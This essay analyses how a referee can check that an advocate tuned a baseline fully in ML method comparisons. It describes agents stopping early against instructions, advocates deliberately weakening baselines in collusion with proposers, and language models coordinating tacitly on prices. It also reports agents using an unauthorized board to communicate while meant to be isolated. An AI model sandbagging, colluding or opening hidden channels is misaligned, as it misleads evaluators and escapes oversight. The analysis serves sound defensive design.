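Prime Intellect's two agents on the NanoGPT optimizer track show how tuning can go wrong over days instead of hours. Codex, one of the agents, could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It waited about 74 hours between trying one variant of Muon and a closely related one. It also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, which is risky because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, as Wen and colleagues show.

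Claude had the opposite fault of stopping too soon. In its first run it stopped after writing "every marginal lever exhausted", then resumed two minutes later. After a few more failed attempts it stopped again and waited about two and a half hours for the staff, although it had instructions to continue. Its best result before the agents exchanged notes was 3,100 steps, and in later runs it reached 3,040 and then 2,930. Some of this improvement came from ideas that other people had published in the meantime, so Claude may have been nearly right that it had exhausted the methods it knew. Still, an agent's statement that nothing is left to try is poor evidence that the baseline is at its best. The staff intervened about 100 times during the project, and a referee would have to decide whether an advocate may have such help.

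In an April 2026 note, METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined the main speedrun, where contestants may change nearly everything. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and made training 31 times as fast. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, graded each record by how original its idea was. Four records were credited to an AI agent and a person together, and none was graded as deep or a breakthrough.

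By METR's count, shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new library, account for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. METR also warns that agents may have seen the winning ideas in their training data, which makes it hard to tell whether they invented anything. Both points would matter less for an advocate than for an inventor, because an advocate can do its job by adjusting settings or remembering a good published configuration. But METR's note doesn't show how reliable the agents are, because nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used, or how closely people directed them.

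Station, one of the four agents, noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring the attention window size for months. People had presumably been tuning that setting without any effect. The ability to notice such a bug would be valuable in an advocate, because one who only compares scores would conclude that the setting doesn't matter.

Results are harder to interpret when an agent tunes and finds little improvement. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on their scientific benchmarks twice, once with full freedom and once with permission only to tune. Tuning alone recovered a small part of the unrestricted agent's gain. On Mars-Bench, it recovered about a tenth; the unrestricted agent did much better there by replacing the underlying network.

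The experiment can't fully show whether the baselines were already close to their best or the agent tuned them badly. The original researchers had tuned ten of the twenty baselines, seven of them with a systematic search. Mars-Bench was one of those seven, so there was probably little left to gain on it. The other ten baselines used fixed settings. If the agent had improved those ten much more than the tuned ones, that would suggest it can tune well when there is room for improvement.

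Agents may also tune too little if nobody tells them to tune. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* reports that giving the AIDE agent explicit guidance on tuning improved its scores in seven of nine data-science competitions. The gains were largest where the unguided agent had done badly. An advocate's reward might have the same effect, but the instructions should still ask for tuning explicitly.

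The complexity of the agent's strategy seems to matter less. Among six research agents in *FML-bench*, two with very different levels of complexity did almost equally well. Final performance was associated with how quickly an agent improved early on, how far it explored from the baseline and how concentrated its search was. These are only associations, and the agents could change much more than settings. But a referee could calculate similar figures from an advocate's log, and would at least notice a search that stayed close to its starting point.

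### Testing the advocate on a known answer

A referee can't measure how far B is below B\* on the task that matters, but can test the advocate on a different task where a strong configuration is already known. Researchers who study how to bring out hidden abilities in AI models use the same idea. They train a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then ask other people to recover the skill without the password. Because the researchers know the model has the skill, they can attribute any failure to the search.

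In a known-answer test, the referee starts the advocate from a poor configuration, hides the strong one and sets the usual budget. If the starting configuration scores B0, the strong one scores Bₖ and the advocate's choice scores B, the share of the known improvement that the advocate recovered is

(B − B0) / (Bₖ − B0)

Suppose the baseline scores 70 at the start, the advocate tunes it to 76, and the referee knows of a configuration that scores 78. The advocate has then recovered 75% of the 8-point gap. This share can exceed 100%, because the advocate may find a better configuration than the referee's.

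*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) works in much the same way. It tests whether agents can reproduce the improvements behind 21 known speedrun records and measures how much of each speedup they recover. With 20 steps and no hints, the agents recovered no more than 20% of the speedup. They did best when the hints included pseudocode, an outline of the program. The agents used 2025 models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and they had to write new code, which is harder than tuning. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a present-day advocate would do, but the design is easy to adapt.

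The result of such a test can change how a referee reads a margin. In the image example, the advocate raised the baseline from 78.0 to 81.2, while the new method scored 82.0. If the advocate usually recovers 90% of what is available, the true improvement would be about 3.2/0.9, or 3.6 points, and B\* would be about 81.6. If it usually recovers 75%, B\* would be about 82.3 and the baseline could beat the new method. The new method's lead survives only if the advocate recovers more than

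(81.2 − 78.0) / (82.0 − 78.0) = 80%

This correction is rough, because an advocate who does well on one task may do badly on another, and the proposer probably didn't tune the new method fully either. If the referee gives the proposer the same test and the proposer and advocate recover similar shares, the correction to the margin is smaller.

A few successes don't prove much. Suppose the advocate passes a test if it recovers at least 90%. After ten passes in ten tests, the referee can be 95% confident only that the advocate passes more than about 74% of such tests. To be 95% confident that the pass rate is above 95%, the referee needs to see 59 passes in a row.

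The tests also have to resemble the real job. An AI advocate may have read the best published settings for AdamW, in which case a test with AdamW on a standard dataset measures its memory, which is useful on familiar tasks but not on new ones. The referee could change the data or the model so that the best learning rate moves, then run its own long search to find the new one. It could also plant a fault, such as a setting that the code silently ignores or a warmup that ends in a sudden drop, and check whether the advocate reports it. An ordinary tuning test would miss this skill.

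### Would several advocates do better?

Hiring three advocates who search at random in the same space is no better than tripling one advocate's budget. If each trial has a 5% chance of finding a good configuration, an advocate with 30 trials finds none 21% of the time. The chance that three such advocates all find none is 1%, the same as for one advocate with 90 trials.

Extra advocates help more if they search in different places. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the good configurations lie outside the range everybody considers normal. One advocate then fails about 29% of the time and three fail about 11% of the time, but adding more advocates can't bring the failure rate below 10% if they all stay in the normal range. They would all report similar scores, and the referee might take their agreement as proof that the baseline was at its best.

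Researchers have shared such blind spots before. Wen and colleagues list seven earlier papers that used the GPT-3 recipe with its low learning rate. Because all seven copied this weak configuration from the same place, their agreement isn't independent confirmation of it. Semenov and colleagues found two more common habits that hurt AdamW. Many researchers use a decay rate for past squared gradients that did worse in long training runs than a slower one. Many also stop lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, though lowering it to a hundredth gave clearly better results.

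AI agents may likewise share habits because they learn from much the same papers and code. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) compared research campaigns by different models, with one agent or several, on finding relevant support tickets for a telecommunications company. The agents rarely proposed a newer or larger network. This is only indirect evidence, because a baseline's advocate usually couldn't replace the network. But agents that overlook the same kind of change might also overlook the same settings.

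Agents that exchange notes become even less independent. In Prime Intellect's first run, before they shared anything, Claude reached the target in 3,100 steps and Codex in 3,296. In the second run, each started with the other's earlier results, and they finished within three steps of each other, at 3,040 and 3,037. Both agents got below 2,960 in the next run, so their close agreement in the second did not mean that the optimizer had reached its limit.

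A referee should therefore choose advocates who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a human expert, a conventional tuner and an AI agent, and keep their logs separate until all have finished. The referee could then show those logs to one last advocate and pay only for improvement over the best score so far. If the first three had reached 81.2, the last would earn nothing for matching that score, so it would have good reason to start with configurations the others had not tried.

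## Could the two sides collude?

An advocate may also submit a weak baseline on purpose. Suppose that in the image example it submits a configuration that scores 79.5, although one that scores 81.2 exists. The referee then reports a margin of 2.5 points instead of 0.8. The advocate may have agreed with the proposer to hold the better configuration back, or it may have stopped searching early to save effort. Or the two sides may be similar AI models that overlook the same settings, which happen to matter more for the baseline. Only the agreement is collusion, but the referee can't tell these cases apart from the score alone.

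To tell these cases apart, the referee can read the advocate's log, or change one part of the arrangement and see whether the score rises:

| | Agreement with the proposer | Saved effort | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log is likely to contain | A good configuration that the advocate didn't submit, or a gap | Few useful trials | Many trials in a narrow range |
| Effect of paying the advocate more per point | Large, once the agreement stops being profitable | Baseline improves | Little or none |
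| Effect of bringing in a proposer the advocate doesn't know | Baseline improves | None | None |

The log is the weakest of these checks because a proposer can also pay the advocate not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what a supervisor has found from a payment to stop supervising. The second kind leaves no trace in the log and looks like laziness. The paper shows that an employer can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information with few resources. That may be true for a small image classifier, but it is hardly true for a language model that takes days to train.

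### When does weakening the baseline pay?

Suppose that the referee pays the proposer w units per point of margin and the advocate v units per point of improvement in the baseline. Together they earn

w(N − B) + v(B − B0) = wN − vB0 + (v − w)B

Lowering B by one point therefore changes their joint pay by w − v. If w is 3 and v is 1, hiding 1.2 points of improvement earns the proposer 3.6 more units and costs the advocate 1.2. Both are better off if the proposer secretly pays the advocate any amount between 1.2 and 3.6 units.

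With equal weights, the proposer gains exactly what the advocate loses, so no secret payment can benefit both. If both weights are 1, the pair earns N − B0, or 4 units in the image example, no matter how well the baseline scores. If v is larger than w, the pair earns more by making the baseline stronger.

This protection disappears if the proposer earns a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose v is still 1, and the proposer gets 5 units for a margin of at least 1.0 and nothing for a smaller one. The honest margin is 0.8, which is too small for the bonus. Weakening the baseline by 0.2 points costs the advocate 0.2 units but earns the proposer 5, so together they gain 4.8. The referee would have to pay the advocate more than 25 units per point to make this unprofitable.

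Random variation between seeds makes the damage worse. With five seeds per side, the margin has a standard error of about 0.32, so the pair can't count on hitting exactly 1.0. With an honest advocate, the proposer would have a 27% chance of getting the bonus by luck. The pair does best by weakening the baseline by about 0.8 points, which raises the chance of a bonus to 97%. The referee would then report a margin of about 1.6, twice the true one.

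A referee can avoid offering such a bonus, but others often offer one. For example, a conference either accepts a paper or rejects it, and a company either adopts a new method or doesn't. Outside rewards that rise steadily with the margin also increase the pair's gain from colluding. If each point is worth another u units to the proposer in reputation or funding, the pair gains w + u − v by hiding it. To prevent this, the referee would have to set v to at least w + u, but it rarely knows u.

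### Motives that remain at equal weights

At equal weights, the pair's pay doesn't depend on B, so every trial on the baseline wastes their money. In the earlier example, accuracies are spread evenly over ten points and a trial costs 0.01 units. An honest advocate who earns 1 unit per point runs 31 trials, but a colluding pair would run none and share the savings. Raising v slightly above w doesn't help much. If v exceeds w by 0.1, the pair would run nine trials and fall about one point short of the baseline's best score, compared with 0.31 points for the honest advocate. Free computing time removes most of this motive, though the advocate can still save its own working hours.

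Repeated rounds give the two sides another motive to collude if the referee uses the baseline from one round as the starting score for the next. Suppose the advocate could raise the baseline from 78.0 to 81.2 but submits 80.2. It loses 1 unit now, and the proposer gains 1. The next round starts at 80.2, so the advocate can submit 81.2 and earn the unit it gave up. Over the two rounds, the pair comes out one unit ahead, even though the weights were equal in both. The referee can prevent this by using a different baseline each round.

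Two parties who take turns as proposer and advocate can also collude. If each tunes the baseline less thoroughly when the other proposes a new method, their payments from the referee cancel over two rounds, but both save effort and get an impressive result to publish.

If one company owns both sides, it receives both payments and doesn't care which side earns them, so the sides can collude without a secret payment. The company may also gain far more from announcing the new method than the referee pays for the whole comparison.

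It is less clear whether two copies of one AI model would collude. If each copy pursues only its own reward, they are ordinary opponents. But a developer might train the model on the total reward from both roles, and if the two are weighted equally, the model has no reason to tune the baseline. Learning systems can find ways to increase their combined reward without any agreement, as the designer and the antagonist appear to have done in the robot trial of PAIRED.

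### Collusion in organizations

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, where an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. Jean Tirole argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986) that coalitions inside such a hierarchy can considerably reduce supervision and communication. An advocate resembles a supervisor who can hide evidence but can't forge it. The owner can guard against collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much to reveal evidence as the worker would pay to keep it hidden. In a baseline comparison, that means setting v no lower than w.

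To collude, a worker and a supervisor must also be able to reach a deal and keep it. Much of the earlier theory assumed that they couldn't enforce one, or that the owner could stop them at no cost. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, dropped this assumption. They let the agents communicate and collude while each still had private information, and worked out which contracts would withstand collusion. They also discussed the costs of making side deals.

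An example shows how private information can block a deal between a proposer and an advocate. Suppose each hidden point is worth w = 1.5 units to the proposer and loses the advocate v = 1, and the advocate has an even chance of having found an extra 2 points for the baseline. If the advocate hid them, the proposer would gain 3 units and the advocate would lose 2, so a payment between 2 and 3 would benefit both. But an advocate who has found nothing will make the same offer. If the proposer can't tell the difference, the offer is worth only 1.5 units on average, and an advocate with something to hide won't accept less than 2, so the deal fails even though w is larger than v.

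If p is the chance that the advocate has something to hide, the deal works only when pw is at least v. The referee can therefore make collusion harder by keeping the advocate's log from the proposer until the final test is over. The advocate might still show the log in secret, but the proposer would still have to trust the advocate not to take the money and submit the good configuration anyway.

A referee can get more information by hiring a second advocate to check the first, but the two advocates can also collude. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study a public project in which the agents' private information tends to agree. In their model, the organizer gets a less efficient outcome when the agents can collude. Two advocates for the same baseline are in a similar position, because if one finds it easy to improve, the other probably does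 too. A referee might pay each advocate less when its score falls behind the other's. That would expose one lazy advocate, but not two who agreed to stop tuning at a score of 79.5.

### Language models that coordinate without being told to

The evidence on whether AI agents collude comes from other games, mainly ones about prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a while before both gradually returned to high prices.

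Unlike Q-learning, language models don't need a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, both agents set prices simultaneously. Each then received both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer.

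The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One version again stressed long-run profit, while the other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the one that stressed profit, and total profits there came close to what a monopolist would have earned. Small differences in wording therefore changed how much the agents coordinated, which is a problem for a referee who has to write instructions for an advocate.

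Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. They reset the runs to earlier points, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. On average, the agent raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them probably explains only part of the result. The agents also behaved as if they were using rewards and punishments, cutting prices after a competitor cut its price and raising them after a competitor raised its price. The main findings held up when the two firms used different kinds of pricing algorithm, and with the newer GPT-5.2.

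These sellers both gain from a high price, whereas a proposer and an advocate want B to move in opposite directions. The closest parallel to price collusion is a truce in which both stop tuning. Suppose the proposer earns N − B, the advocate earns B − N, and they can see each other's validation scores. If each side raises its own method's score by a point, neither earns more, and both have spent compute on the trials. Both would be better off stopping, and either could punish the other for breaking the truce by starting to tune again, much as a seller can respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

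If the advocate earns B − B0 instead, the proposer can't punish it this way, because improving the new method doesn't lower the advocate's pay. A single sealed round also prevents such a truce, since neither side can see whether the other has stopped. The pricing experiments are therefore a stronger warning against open rounds and strict opposition than against using an advocate at all.

This kind of coordination seems to get harder with more participants. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (2025), language models bid in repeated auctions where a platform posts a payout and each bidder decides when to accept it. When there were few bidders, the models held out for more than the competitive price without communicating. As the number of bidders grew, they returned to competitive behaviour, as the study's theoretical model predicted.

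A referee shouldn't assume that agents can't communicate just because nobody gave them a channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unauthorized board to exchange messages and coordinate.

### Does having several AI systems make collusion avoidable?

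The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, and again in 2022 and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that even very capable AI systems need not collude. He asks whether people could get reliable answers from systems they don't trust individually. He proposes having some systems suggest answers and others criticize those answers, while making it hard for the systems to cooperate.

According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly, and can see each other's actions. It is also easier if the scheme still works when some of them refuse to join. He argues that designers can usually arrange the opposite conditions, and often have other reasons to. For example, different systems make different mistakes, so using several improves the answers and also makes collusion harder.

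A proposer and an advocate meet most of the conditions for easy collusion if they are copies of one model and take part in many open rounds. There are also only two of them, the fewest that can collude. But with several advocates, a single honest one can defeat the collusion, because the baseline's strength is the best score that anyone achieves.

Suppose three advocates each earn 1 unit per point for their own submission, the proposer earns 3, and the referee uses the best submission. If all three advocates could reach the same score, hiding a point would cost them 3 units in total, which is as much as the proposer would gain. The referee could create the same balance at the same cost by paying one advocate 3 units per point. But with three advocates, the proposer has to persuade all of them, and each may suspect that another will refuse.

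Critics reply that this underestimates very intelligent systems. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, they say, it is unwise to expect a human arrangement to keep them from doing so. The systems might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason and cooperate only with those likely to cooperate in return. Copies of one model could do this most easily. Some critics add that opposed rewards would prevent cooperation only if the systems' goals were exact opposites, and that nobody knows how to give an AI system such precise goals.

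Others accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but expect two-player contests to fail as the players become more capable. There are also practical objections, since most leading models have learned from much of the same text and developers can't easily restrict communication between systems that use the internet.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. He also agrees that for some purposes several copies should count as a single source of information. However, a referee has to know whether one particular arrangement works. The critics mostly worry about systems far more capable than people, with much to gain from cooperating. Two agents in a single sealed comparison have little to gain beyond their pay, so the argument about predicting each other's reasoning seems less pressing there. The objections about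 copies and shared training, though, already apply to today's models.

### Remedies and their limits

Equal weights are the simplest remedy, because the referee only has to choose two numbers. They remove the gain from moving pay between the two sides, but not the gains from outside rewards or saved effort. The referee should therefore set v somewhat above w, pay for the computing time, and avoid any bonus for reaching a target. With v above w, however, the pair would gain by slipping the proposer's new idea into the baseline, so the referee needs a clear rule about which changes the advocate may make.

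An open bounty brings in people who have no part in the agreement. After the advocate has submitted, anyone may offer a stronger configuration and earn a reward for each point of improvement. The referee holds back the proposer's pay until the offer closes. If an outsider finds the hidden improvement with probability q, the pair's expected gain from hiding one point falls to

(1 − q)w − v

With w at 3 and v at 1, the bounty makes collusion unprofitable if outsiders succeed more than two-thirds of the time. With the 5-unit bonus in the earlier example, outsiders would have to succeed more than 96% of the time, because the pair gains so much by hiding only 0.2 points.

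If the bounty pays more per point than the advocate earns, the advocate can hold back a good configuration and have a friend submit it. The baseline still ends up strong, so the comparison remains accurate, but the referee loses money. If the bounty pays too little, few outsiders will spend computing time on a baseline that an expert has already tuned. Raising the bounty until somebody accepts would be much like the auction experiment, where small groups learned to wait. A fixed bounty open to many people avoids this.

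Choosing an advocate from a different developer helps most with shared blind spots, and it rules out an agreement between identical copies. It protects less against tacit coordination. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, prices stayed high even when the firms used different algorithms. The two developers may also have a business relationship, or each may hope for lenient treatment when the other tests its methods.

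A conventional tuning program is a useful extra advocate because it can't negotiate. If the referee runs one and the program gets the baseline to 80.9, the other advocate can hide at most 0.3 points. That limits the damage when pay rises steadily, but 0.3 points would still be enough to win the bonus in the example.

Rotation makes secret deals harder to enforce. In the earlier case, where w is 3, v is 1 and the pair hides 1.2 points, each side gains 1.2 units if the proposer pays 2.4 in advance. The advocate could instead keep the money and submit the good configuration, which would earn it another 1.2 units once but end all future deals. It therefore keeps its promise only if it expects to work with the same proposer at least once more.

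If about nine more rounds are likely and the referee draws the advocate at random from a pool of three, the same advocate and proposer can expect to meet three more times, and their deal still holds. The referee would need a pool of at least ten to prevent this. That many experts on one baseline may not exist, and those who do probably know each other, so a dishonest advocate could lose its reputation with every proposer at once. Frequent rotation also wastes experience. Drawing from ten copies of the same AI model would not count as rotation.

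Random known-answer tests can reveal whether an advocate is lazy or has a blind spot, but they reveal collusion only if the advocate can't recognize them. A colluding advocate who notices that no proposer would benefit will tune honestly. The referee should therefore mix the tests with real comparisons and include a proposer in each one, perhaps with a renamed copy of the baseline as the "new method". The two methods are equally good by construction, so if the baseline keeps losing to its own copy, something is wrong with the advocate.

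Small amounts of weakening are still hard to detect. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the baseline's average score has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than the 0.2 points an advocate would hold back to win the bonus. Honest searches also vary, and a random search of 30 trials in the ten-point example typically falls about 0.3 points short. A referee would need to average over many tests to notice an advocate regularly holding back 0.2 points, but would need only a few to catch one holding back 1.7.
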